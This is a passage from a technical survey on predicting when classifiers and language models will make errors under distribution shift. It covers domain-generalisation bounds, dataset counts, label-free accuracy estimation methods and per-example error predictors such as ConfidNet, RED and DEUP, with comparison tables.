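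With 1 million examples in 300 domains, the first term in the brackets is 0.00033 and the second is 0.0000009. Their sum is about 1/3,000, so the million examples give about as much information about average accuracy as 3,000 independent ones. The 95% margin is 1.4 points, compared with 0.08 points for a million independent examples. Collecting 10 million examples from the same 300 domains would barely change the margin, but doubling the number of domains would double the effective sample size.

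This calculation doesn't apply to comparisons within a domain. If we measure how much worse a classifier does on blurred photographs than on sharp ones from the same camera, the differences between cameras cancel out, and all million photographs help to measure the effect of blur. An error predictor may therefore learn this effect very well. If the effect is similar for all 300 cameras, it will probably be similar for a new one too.

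### How fast error falls with the number of domains

*Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) summarises a standard way to describe this problem in learning theory. Each domain is a point in a space of domains. The domains in the training data are the training examples, and new domains are the test examples.

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives an early result on how many tasks a learner needs. The learner sees several related tasks and uses them to choose a set of candidate rules for future tasks. To keep the average error on new tasks at most $\varepsilon$ above the average on the training tasks, it is enough for the number of training tasks to grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the logarithm of a measure of how many sets the learner can choose from. More tasks can reduce the number of examples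 needed from each, but the guarantee does not hold if there are too few tasks, however many examples each has.

The constants in this result are far too conservative. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula requires more than 50,000 tasks even in the simplest case. Yet Baxter describes an earlier experiment in which a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters worked for learning to recognise 2,600 others.

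Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, separate the two sources of error. They study blood tests that measure many individual cells from each patient, so that a patient is a domain and a cell is an example. With $N$ patients and $n$ cells from each, the gap between average error in training and on new patients is, in the simplest case, at most about

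$$A\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}} + \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ do not depend on the amount of data. Measuring more cells shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. With 300 patients, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is 0.058, and halving it would take 1,200 patients. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) notes that the bound generally gets worse if one treats all the data as a single large domain. A record of which hospital each scan came from is therefore worth keeping.

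These are upper bounds, so extra examples per domain might still help. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) proves both upper and lower bounds on the share of new domains where the learned rule does badly, assuming that some candidate rule does reasonably well on every domain. With $n$ training domains, that share falls roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the largest number of domains for which every pattern of success and failure is produced by some candidate rule.

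With $d = 10$ and 300 domains, $d/n$ is about 3%. The guarantee has an extra factor of $\log^2 n$, about 33 here, so it is vacuous at that size. The lower bound lacks this factor and holds even with unlimited examples from each domain, although it requires a slightly enlarged family of domains. If the domains are similar enough, $d$ is 1, which makes the result more encouraging.

Dwork and colleagues also show why training on pooled data can be a mistake. Suppose one rule has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and another has no error on half of the domains and an error of 0.5 on the rest. Training on the pooled data favours the second rule, because its average error is 0.25. Their method minimises the error on the worst domain, so it would choose the first. Their guarantee also covers models that predict numbers, including error predictors. An error predictor trained on scans pooled across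 hospitals could have a good average score but be useless at half of the hospitals.

All of these results assume that new domains are drawn at random from the same source as the old ones. A hospital in another country, with equipment that none of the training hospitals has, may not fit that assumption. Wang, Bai and colleagues consider it infeasible to generalise to unrestricted domains, so they limit how far a new domain may differ from a common reference.

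### Counts in real collections

The table counts the groups in some well-known collections. The first ten rows are the WILDS datasets. Super-NaturalInstructions (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a set of language tasks with written instructions, collected from 88 contributors. BIG-bench is another set of language tasks. MMLU and SuperGPQA (2025) are sets of exam questions.

| Collection | Groups | Examples | Average per group |
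|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | 5 hospitals | 455,954 | 91,191 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 16 demographic groups | 448,000 | groups overlap |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | 46 (23 countries, urban and rural) | 19,669 | 428 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat photographs) | 47 places and times | 6,515 | 139 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 51 batches | 125,510 | 2,461 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 80 (16 years, 5 regions) | 523,846 | 6,548 |
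| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 323 cameras | 203,029 | 629 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 2,586 users | 539,502 | 209 |
| Py150 (computer code) | 8,421 repositories | 150,000 | 18 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 120,084 core structures | 437,929 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 57 subjects | 14,042 | 246 |
| BIG-bench | 204 tasks | varies by task | varies by task |
| SuperGPQA | 285 subjects | 26,529 | 93 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,616 tasks | 5 million | 3,106 |

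Among the WILDS datasets, only iWildCam has both more than 100 groups and an average of at least 385 examples per group. Even there, the average is misleading because the camera with the most photographs has 3,490 times as many as the camera with the fewest, according to *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation*. The counts also include examples used to train the model itself, and an error predictor shouldn't learn from those examples.

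A model's accuracy doesn't necessarily differ between groups with different names. Koh and colleagues left out several datasets because models did about as well on the new groups as on the old ones. In the datasets they kept, the differences can be large. On FMoW, a classifier that identifies land use from satellite images was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Information about a gap like that would help in predicting errors, but FMoW has only five regions from which an error predictor could learn what causes one.

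Super-NaturalInstructions comes closest to supplying many well-measured groups, but its tasks resemble one another. The 1,616 tasks fall into 76 types, such as question answering and text rewriting. If the accuracies of tasks of the same type have a correlation of 0.1, the tasks are equivalent to about 530 independent ones under the clustering formula. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 145. For their experiments in English, Wang, Mishra and colleagues had 757 training tasks left after excluding the test tasks and any others from the same datasets.

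These experiments also compared adding tasks with adding examples per task. The researchers trained a language model to follow instructions and tested it on types of task it had not seen. Its score rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of training tasks, all the way to 757, but stopped improving at 64 examples per task. A smaller model trained on 757 tasks did about as well as a larger one trained on 128. The experiments measured how well models performed new tasks, not how well they predicted their errors, but the results fit the theory that variety matters more than volume. An error predictor would probably need more than 64 examples per task, since 64 marks measure an accuracy of 50% only to within 12 percentage points.

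Making new groups by hand is slow. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), BIG-bench had 450 authors from 132 institutions, or more than two authors per task. Some of its tasks are also small. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that when other researchers selected a harder subset, BIG-bench Hard, they kept only 23 tasks, partly because they excluded any with fewer than 103 examples.

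Blurring or otherwise altering images is an easy way to create extra groups, but Koh and colleagues warn that a model's robustness to artificial changes may not carry over to real ones.

### Whether web text supplies more groups

Web text contains far more kinds of input than any benchmark includes. It covers a vast number of websites, authors and topics. Nobody has to label these groups by hand, because a web address identifies the site and a program can sort pages by topic or style.

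When a language model predicts the next word, its guess is right if it matches the word that follows in the text, so anyone can measure the model's accuracy on thousands of websites without paying for labels. An error predictor for this task would have plenty of groups to learn from, though pages that copy or resemble one another would reduce the effective number.

People usually want to know something else, such as whether the model's answer to a medical question is correct. A web page may contain the question, but not a grade for the model's answer. A group of ungraded questions provides no evidence of the model's accuracy on that group. An error predictor that gives the model a 0.9 chance of being right on those questions would fit the data as well as one that gives it a 0.5 chance.

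Another language model could mark the answers, but the error predictor would learn to predict that model's verdicts. If both models make the same mistake, the wrong answer will be marked as right. Programs can mark some answers more reliably, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with a known solution. This produces many marks, but only for questions whose answers a program can check. Legal advice would be a new kind of input for an error predictor trained on these marks, and there would be no marks to show whether it still works.

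Unmarked data can still help indirectly, because a network trained on it may learn simple features that let an error predictor train on fewer marks.

Unmarked inputs from a new domain can also show how it differs from earlier ones. Blanchard and colleagues give their classifier a summary of all the unlabelled inputs from the new domain along with the input to classify. In their experiments, this worked better than pooling the training data. An error predictor could use a batch of scans from a new hospital in the same way. But it would still need marked scans from many hospitals to learn which differences between batches lower the model's accuracy.

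## Experiments that predict accuracy on whole datasets

Several teams have trained models to predict accuracy on a whole dataset, such as one hospital's scans, instead of on single inputs. Each training example is a dataset. The input is a summary of its unlabelled photographs or questions, and the target is the fraction that a given model gets right, rather than a single right-or-wrong result. However, there are few distinct real datasets to train on.

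### A thousand datasets from one

Deng and Zheng (2021), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, got around the shortage by making their own datasets. One of their classifiers sorts photographs into 12 categories, such as dogs, buses and bottles. They trained it on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then followed these steps:

1. Take a "seed" set of labelled photographs from the same source that the classifier did not train on.
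2. Cut out the objects and replace the backgrounds with patches of another picture.
3. Apply three of six alterations, chosen at random. The six change the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness, rotation and position.
4. Run the classifier on the altered photographs. The objects are still the same, so the original labels show how accurate it is.
5. Repeat with other backgrounds and alterations to get 1,000 sets for training and 600 for validation.
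6. Train a regression to predict the accuracy on each set from a summary of its images.

The summary uses the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. Deng and Zheng measure how far these features have moved from those of the original training photographs, using the Fréchet distance:

$$\|\mu_0-\mu\|^2+\text{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_0+\Sigma-2(\Sigma_0\Sigma)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features in the new set, and $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are those of the training photographs. Accuracy was lower on sets at a larger distance, with a rank correlation of about −0.91 between distance and accuracy. A linear regression predicts accuracy from this distance alone, while a small neural network also uses the mean and a compressed version of the covariance.

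Deng and Zheng did the same for a classifier of handwritten digits, then tested both classifiers on real datasets. The last column of the table shows the share of inputs on which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.8, a measure that involves no regression.

| Test set | True accuracy | Linear regression | Neural network | Confidence above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 8.0% |
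| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% | 37.2% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 84.3% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% | 86.5% |

The neural network was never off by more than about 4 points. The linear regression did badly on Caltech. The plain backgrounds in Caltech's photographs make them look unlike the training data but also easy to classify, so a dataset can be far from the training data without being difficult.

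Counting confident answers worked slightly better than the neural network on the photographs but failed on the digits, where its estimates were 17 and 27 points too low. It also depends heavily on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, its typical error on the photographs rose from 2.3 to 7.0 points.

### How far manufactured groups transfer

The 1,000 training sets all show the same objects because they come from a single seed set. They differ only in their backgrounds and in six alterations, so the regression can learn only how accuracy depends on those. Generating more sets from the same seed set would not add other kinds of variation.

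Deng and Zheng's network also worked on some alterations it had not trained on, such as shearing and cutting out part of the image. On six altered versions of the real photographs, its predictions were off by 0.5 to 5.8 points. But Deng and Zheng acknowledge that the method assumes real changes resemble the artificial ones. It would still output an accuracy for a dataset with entirely different categories, but that accuracy would be wrong.

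Guillory, Shankar and colleagues tested the assumption on a larger scale in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). They fitted regressions on artificially corrupted photographs for 12 kinds of neural network trained on ImageNet. Then they tested the regressions on other artificial corruptions and on natural changes, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artworks. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

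| Estimate | Other artificial corruptions | Natural changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy stays the same | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence, no regression | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Fréchet distance with regression | 3.9 | above 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences with regression | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as any other measure on artificial corruptions, but on natural changes it did worse than the classifier's average confidence. A test on held-out corruptions would not have revealed this problem.

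A better summary of each set helps, but the choice of training sets still matters. Wang, Chen and Su (2023), in *Toward Auto-Evaluation with Confidence-Based Category Relation-Aware Regression*, summarised each set by the classifier's confidences in every category. On one collection of real photographs, their method had a typical error of 2.7 points, compared with 7.0 for the best earlier method. On another, its error was 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 for an earlier method. They attribute their weaker results to the design of the artificial training sets.

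### Estimates that need little or no fitting

The difference of confidences, which did best in Guillory and colleagues' tests, predicts a classifier's accuracy on new data by subtracting the fall in its average confidence from its known accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 76% of familiar photographs, with an average confidence of 82%, and its average confidence on new photographs is 70%. Subtracting the 12-point fall from 76% gives a predicted accuracy of 64%, whereas average confidence alone would give 70%. The method assumes that the classifier is as overconfident on the new photographs as on the familiar ones.

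Without a regression, this estimate was off by only 7.2 points on natural changes. Fitting a regression to the corrupted photographs reduced the error to 5.0 points. But on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because they fool ImageNet classifiers, the fitted estimate was off by 38.9 points.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, returned to counting confident answers but found a way to choose the cut-off. If a classifier is right on 80% of familiar labelled inputs, they set the cut-off so that 80% of those inputs have confidence scores above it. The predicted accuracy on a new dataset is the share of its inputs scoring above the same cut-off. This method, which they call average thresholded confidence, works with the top probability as the score, but usually works better with a score based on the entropy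 of all the probabilities.

The table compares it with other methods after temperature scaling, again in percentage points. The method in the disagreement column trains two networks on the same data with different random choices and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which they disagree.

| Data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
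|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

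In the last two rows, the categories are familiar but their subtypes are new. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. Every method's error was much larger in these rows.

Garg and colleagues also fitted a regression to the difference of confidences, using familiar kinds from Living-17. This reduced the method's error on new kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but thresholded confidence was off by only 10.2 points without any regression. Labelled datasets from one family of shifts therefore helped somewhat with another, but less than thresholding the classifier's own confidence did.

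### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues proved that these failures are unavoidable in general. Suppose we know everything about the original source, including its labels, and everything about the new inputs except their labels. Even then, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if this information and our assumptions about the shift determine how likely each label is for each input. If two labellings are still possible, some classifier has a different accuracy under each.

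A small example shows how this happens. Half of the patients at one hospital have a disease. A shadow appears on 90% of sick patients' scans and 30% of healthy patients' scans, so a shadow appears on 60% of all scans. A classifier that answers "sick" whenever there is a shadow is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, only 36% of scans show a shadow, which could have either of two explanations:

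- The disease looks the same but is rarer, affecting 10% of patients. The classifier's accuracy is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72%.
- A shadow means the same as before. At the first hospital, 75% of patients with a shadow were sick and 87.5% of those without one were healthy. If that still holds, the accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875 = 83%.

The unlabelled scans are the same in both cases, so they can't show which assumption is true. Either assumption would be enough to calculate the accuracy, but a method that gives the right answer under one must give the wrong answer under the other. A few hundred labelled scans would probably show which assumption is true.

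The theorem doesn't rule out good estimates in practice, because neither trained networks nor real shifts are arbitrary. But it means that a good record on past shifts is evidence only about similar shifts.

### Agreement between many networks

Researchers trained many networks on the same data and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs. For many shifts, the results fell almost exactly on a straight line after the researchers rescaled the accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Anyone who knew the line could predict a network's accuracy on the shifted inputs from its accuracy on familiar ones, but finding the line required labels for the shifted inputs.

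Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the share of inputs on which two networks agree follows nearly the same line as their accuracy. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so they could fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy.

On FMoW, for example, the agreement line has a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. It predicts 54.8% accuracy on the shifted images for a network that is right on 60% of the familiar ones. The line fitted to actual accuracies gives 53.1%, so the agreement line is off by 1.7 percentage points.

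Baek and colleagues report average errors of 2 points or less on the datasets where agreement follows a line. On Camelyon17 (tissue images from five hospitals) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs), neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line closely. Someone without labels would still have seen that the agreement was scattered and known not to trust the estimate.

This check is useful but not a guarantee, because it relies on a pattern that Baek and colleagues observed in neural networks. The two lines did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests. Garg and colleagues' argument also implies that the same agreement could in principle occur with different labels. The method needs a collection of networks for the same task, and Baek and colleagues had at least 150 for most shifts.

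### Predicting the size of the mistake

In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) estimated a classifier's accuracy on a new dataset by averaging the outputs of an ordinary error predictor. Because such estimates can be wrong, they also trained an "uncertainty model" to predict how far the estimates tend to be from the true accuracy.

Elder and colleagues trained the uncertainty model on examples of accuracy estimates going wrong, which they created from 15 public datasets of tabular data on subjects such as bank marketing and credit card defaults. They split each dataset in two by the value of one feature, then drew the training and deployment data from the two parts in different proportions. This gave about 300 scenarios for each dataset, ranging from no drift to no overlap between the training and deployment data. To test the method on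 one dataset, they trained the uncertainty model on the other 14.

The uncertainty model's inputs included changes in confidence and how easily another model could distinguish the old data from the new. Elder and colleagues scored its margins with a penalty for being either too narrow to cover the actual error or wider than necessary. Its average penalty was 1.33, compared with 1.77 for the best simple alternative. On a second kind of simulated drift, which it had not trained on, the penalties were 0.97 and 1.15 respectively.

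So experience with other datasets does transfer to a new one. But the thousands of scenarios come from only 14 datasets, and both kinds of drift come from resampling rows according to their features. This changes how common each kind of input is without changing what its label is likely to be, as in the hospital example when a shadow means the same as before. These experiments therefore can't show how reliable the margins would be if the relation between inputs and labels changed.

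### Language models on new tasks

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, applied the idea to four language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model a few solved examples in the prompt and had it answer questions from a new dataset. They then sorted the model's confidences on that dataset and took evenly spaced values from the sorted list, which they call the dataset's confidence profile. Finally, they trained a regression to predict accuracy from the profile.

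They measured accuracy 42,360 times, but mostly by varying the prompt on the same 91 datasets: 57 exam subjects from MMLU, 21 other multiple-choice datasets and 13 sets of questions without answer options. They treated each collection separately and trained on four fifths of it, so they fitted each regression to about 46, 17 or 10 datasets.

The most accurate type of regression was off by 5.9 points on average. Across the settings, the best regressions saved the work of labelling about 40 examples per task. However, for three of the four language models, the average accuracy on the training subjects was a better forecast on MMLU. Two of those models had average accuracies of about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little variation to predict.

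The regression looks more useful for LLaMA-13B, whose accuracy varied much more between subjects. Its predictions were off by 5.0 points, compared with 9.9 for predicting the average accuracy every time. But the model's average confidence, which requires no training on other subjects, was off by only 5.1 points. Thresholded confidence, the most accurate method on images, was off by more than 20 points in every setting.

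The regression was also poor at finding the best prompt for a given dataset. On average, the prompts it chose gave only about 16% of the improvement that the best prompt gave.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Public test results can also help predict the accuracy of recent language models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected scores for 84 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores were available, and their method, BenchPress, predicts the rest. It first transforms the scores to stretch out those near 0% and 100%. It then adds an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark, and a term for how well the model suits the benchmark. That last term uses only two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.

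When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points. In a harder test, they trained BenchPress only on older models and used it to predict the scores of 27 newly released ones. The median error was 9.2 points when BenchPress was given one of the new model's scores, 4.8 when it was given five and 2.6 when it was given ten. These figures somewhat understate the error, because they count the known scores as predictions with no error.

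Such accuracy is possible because models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. A model that does well on graduate-level science questions usually does well on competition mathematics too. But BenchPress needs other models' scores on a benchmark to predict how a model will do on it, so it could not make predictions for a benchmark that nobody had run.

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, studied that case. They gathered 2,290 results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, on datasets from 1,019 papers. The forecaster saw only a description of the task and how it was tested, with the dataset's name removed. On results from 2025, the average errors were:

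| Forecaster | Average error |
|---|---|
| Always predict the average score | 23.0 points |
| Best regression trained on the other descriptions and scores | 21.2 points |
| GPT-5, with no training on these results | 14.8 points |

The regression was trained on hundreds of datasets but did barely better than predicting the average accuracy every time. GPT-5 did better by using what it had already learned about language models and their tasks. Predictions with an error of 15 points may still be accurate enough for choosing which benchmark to build, but not for replacing the benchmark run itself.

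### An accurate total can hide wrong individual calls

When the shift is of a familiar kind, the better methods often predict a model's accuracy to within about five percentage points. But a regression on whole datasets gives one number for thousands of photographs, so it can't rank them by how likely the model is to be right, and neither can the flat model's constant confidence.

Thresholded confidence can predict a model's accuracy on a dataset correctly while misjudging individual answers. It counts answers above a confidence cut-off as right and those below as wrong, so its total is correct whenever the number of wrong answers above the cut-off equals the number of right answers below it. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right, and 800 answers fall above the cut-off. If 100 of the 800 above the cut-off are wrong, then 100 of the 200 below it are right. The method correctly predicts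 80% accuracy but misses half of the errors, and half of the answers it flags as wrong are right.

Applying the method to smaller datasets doesn't solve this. When Fu and colleagues cut the number of unlabelled questions per dataset from 1,000 to 200, their average error in forecasting one language model's accuracy rose from 2.6 to 3.9 points. On a dataset of one question, thresholded confidence can only predict an accuracy of 0% or 100%, depending on which side of the cut-off the answer's confidence falls.

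## Experiments that predict single errors of image classifiers

Since 2018, researchers have built several kinds of error predictor that judge one photograph at a time instead of a whole dataset. Each is useful only if it predicts errors better than the classifier's confidence (the highest probability the classifier assigns to any category), which requires no extra training. Most did slightly better in their original tests, but few of those improvements held up in other tests.

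### The shortage of errors

A well-trained classifier makes few errors on its own training images. If it classifies 99.9% of 50,000 training images correctly, an error predictor trained on the same images has only 50 errors to learn from. Roughly measuring the error rate for one group of images takes about 15 errors, so 50 are enough for about three groups. With ten categories, there are 90 ways to mistake one for another, and most would appear once or not at all.

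By contrast, the ten-category classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs on its test images. An error predictor trained on 50 errors might have had only a few such examples. The few errors that remain on the training images may also be unusual, such as mislabelled photographs, because the classifier has memorised most of the ordinary difficult images. A predictor that marks every training answer as right already has a Brier score of 0.001, so learning to recognise errors could barely improve its score.

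Three remedies are to collect errors on held-out images, to replace the right-or-wrong label with a finer target, and to create extra errors by altering the images. Each changes what the error predictor learns.

### Hints and predicted losses

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, gave a classifier a second output for its confidence. During training, the classifier receives part of the correct answer as a hint, and a lower confidence brings a larger hint at a higher price. The penalty is

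$$-\log(cp+1-c)-\lambda\log c$$

where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true category, $c$ is the confidence and $\lambda$ sets the price.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25 and $p$ is 0.2. Without a hint ($c=1$), the penalty is 1.61. At a confidence of 0.25, the hint raises the probability to 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8, and the penalty falls to 0.57, including 0.35 for the hint. If $p$ is already 0.9, any hint adds more to the penalty than it removes. The confidence output is computed from the image alone, so it can keep the penalty low only by learning which kinds of image the classifier gets wrong.

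The method's confidence scores often drifted to 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor adjusted the penalty for hints to keep the total penalty near a fixed target. They also gave hints only half the time, because the classifier otherwise relied on them instead of learning difficult cases. Once the classifier had memorised the training set and stopped making errors, it began to give low confidence scores to easy images. The researchers therefore cropped, flipped and partly masked the photographs to make them harder to classify. But errors caused by a missing patch may not resemble the errors a classifier makes on intact photographs.

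The main test of the confidence output was recognising images from other datasets, whose categories the classifier had never learned. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the AUROC on this task rose from 0.94 to 0.97. This task doesn't measure how well the output finds errors on ordinary photographs.

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, gave a model an extra output that predicts the model's loss on each image, so that they could choose which images people should label next. The output uses features from several of the model's layers. They trained it on pairs of images, with a penalty unless the image with the larger loss scored higher by a set margin. Training it to match the loss directly had failed, because losses shrink as the model learns and the output mostly followed that decline.

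On CIFAR-10, the predicted loss put 91% of test pairs in the right order. Labelling the images with the highest predicted loss led to a final accuracy of 91.0%, slightly above the 90.6% from choosing images by the entropy of the classifier's probabilities. Choosing at random led to 87.6%. The predicted loss was more useful for locating people's joints in photographs, where the model doesn't produce category probabilities. There, its correlation with the actual loss was 0.68, compared with 0.45 for an entropy score adapted to the task.

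### ConfidNet

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained an error predictor on a finer target than whether the answer is right. Their small network, ConfidNet, uses a trained classifier's features to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true category. If the classifier gives a photograph of a cat 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", its confidence is 0.6 but ConfidNet's target is 0.3. The classifier's answer must be right if the target is above 0.5 and wrong if it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of categories.

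The main measure in these experiments is average precision. It is computed by ranking the answers from lowest score to highest, finding the share of answers up to each error that were wrong, and averaging those shares. On CIFAR-10, average precision was 0.499 with the finer target and 0.480 when the same network learned from right-or-wrong marks.

But the finer target doesn't give ConfidNet any more errors to learn from. When an answer is right, the probability of the true category is the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is right on 99.9% of the training images, ConfidNet's target equals the confidence for those images, and ConfidNet could fit almost all of the data by copying the confidence.

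The table compares ConfidNet with plain confidence. The last column shows the result of training ConfidNet on a held-out tenth of the images instead.

| Data | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, ConfidNet | Average precision, confidence | Average precision, ConfidNet | Average precision, ConfidNet on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.574 | 0.334 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 | 0.480 |
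| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 | 0.489 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.739 |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.485 | 0.505 | 0.502 |

ConfidNet beat plain confidence on every dataset, but its gain in AUROC was always below 0.01. The large gain in average precision on MNIST came with a very simple classifier.

Training ConfidNet on held-out images to address the shortage of errors helped only on CIFAR-100, and very slightly. On MNIST and SVHN, it made ConfidNet worse than plain confidence. The results differ because of how many errors the held-out images contain. If a digit classifier is right on 98% of both its training images and new ones, 54,000 training images contain 1,080 errors, while 6,000 held-out images contain only 120. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.6% of training images but only 66.0% of held-out ones, so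 5,000 held-out images contain about 1,700 errors, nearly as many as 45,000 training images. Holding out more images would produce more errors but leave fewer images for training the classifier.

A bigger error predictor doesn't seem to help. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a follow-up to ConfidNet, reports that making the error predictor deeper did not change its performance. Yoo and Kweon found a similar result when they enlarged their loss output. The available errors and features probably limit performance more than the predictor's size does.

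### Correcting the confidence and subtracting the noise

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) introduces RED, a method that learns a correction to the classifier's confidence. RED is trained to predict the residual, which is the answer's mark (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a wrong answer has a residual of −0.9 and a right one has a residual of 0.1. If nine out of ten similar answers are right, the residuals average zero and the corrected score stays at 0.9. If only seven are right, the residuals average −0.2 and the score drops to 0.7. RED therefore corrects the confidence for groups of answers where it is miscalibrated, the only groups where an error predictor can improve on it.

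RED estimates the residual with a Gaussian process, which relies on the training examples most similar to the input. If the input is far from all of them, the estimated residual shrinks to zero, leaving the plain confidence. This makes RED fairly safe to use when errors are scarce. Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with plain confidence on 122 datasets, mostly small tables of data. RED's average precision was significantly better on 87 of them and significantly worse on none.

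On CIFAR-10, RED raised average precision from plain confidence's 0.471 to 0.499 for one network and from 0.488 to 0.525 for another. ConfidNet scored slightly below plain confidence, at 0.458 and 0.483. However, every method in this test used only the classifier's final outputs, so ConfidNet lacked the richer features it was designed to use. RED needs at least one error in the training or validation data.

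*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain et al., 2021) trains an error predictor on held-out losses and then subtracts an estimate of the noise. In the earlier example of two clinics with 10% error rates, the result would be zero at the clinic where the staff mislabel a tenth of the scans and 10% at the one with the unfamiliar machine. This is the right quantity for deciding where to collect more data, which is the method's main intended use. A hospital that wants to catch wrong answers should not subtract the noise caused by diseases that look alike, because that noise leads to wrong answers too.

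Estimating the noise requires repeated labels for the same input or outside knowledge, such as an instrument's margin of error. When neither is available, Lahlou and colleagues set the noise to zero, so their method becomes an ordinary error predictor.

They also describe a way to get out-of-sample errors without permanently giving up any training data. The method splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one of them, records its errors on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. If the temporary models are right on 90% of unseen images, 50,000 images would supply about 5,000 errors instead of 50. This requires training several models, and their errors differ somewhat from those of the final model, which learns from all the data.

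### Many methods on the same tests

The original experiments used different datasets, classifiers and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Jaeger and colleagues compared 12 confidence scores, including ConfidNet and the hint method, on the same tests. The tests covered six image datasets and several kinds of shift: new hospitals or cameras, new subtypes of familiar categories, 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths, and new categories.

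They measured the error rate among the answers that remain after discarding the lowest-scoring ones, averaged over every possible cut-off. If four answers are, from highest to lowest score, right, right, wrong and right, the error rates after keeping the top one, two, three and four are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. Unlike AUROC, this measure also improves when the classifier is more accurate. That matters because some methods change the classifier, and one that made it worse by adding obvious errors could improve its AUROC.

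The table shows this average error rate, in percent, for some of the tests. Lower is better. The dropout column shows the results of averaging the classifier's probabilities over 50 runs with random parts switched off.

| Test images | Plain confidence | Confidence with dropout | ConfidNet | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same source | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.3 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
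| CIFAR-100, same source | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 28.9 | 26.9 | 29.0 | 32.7 |
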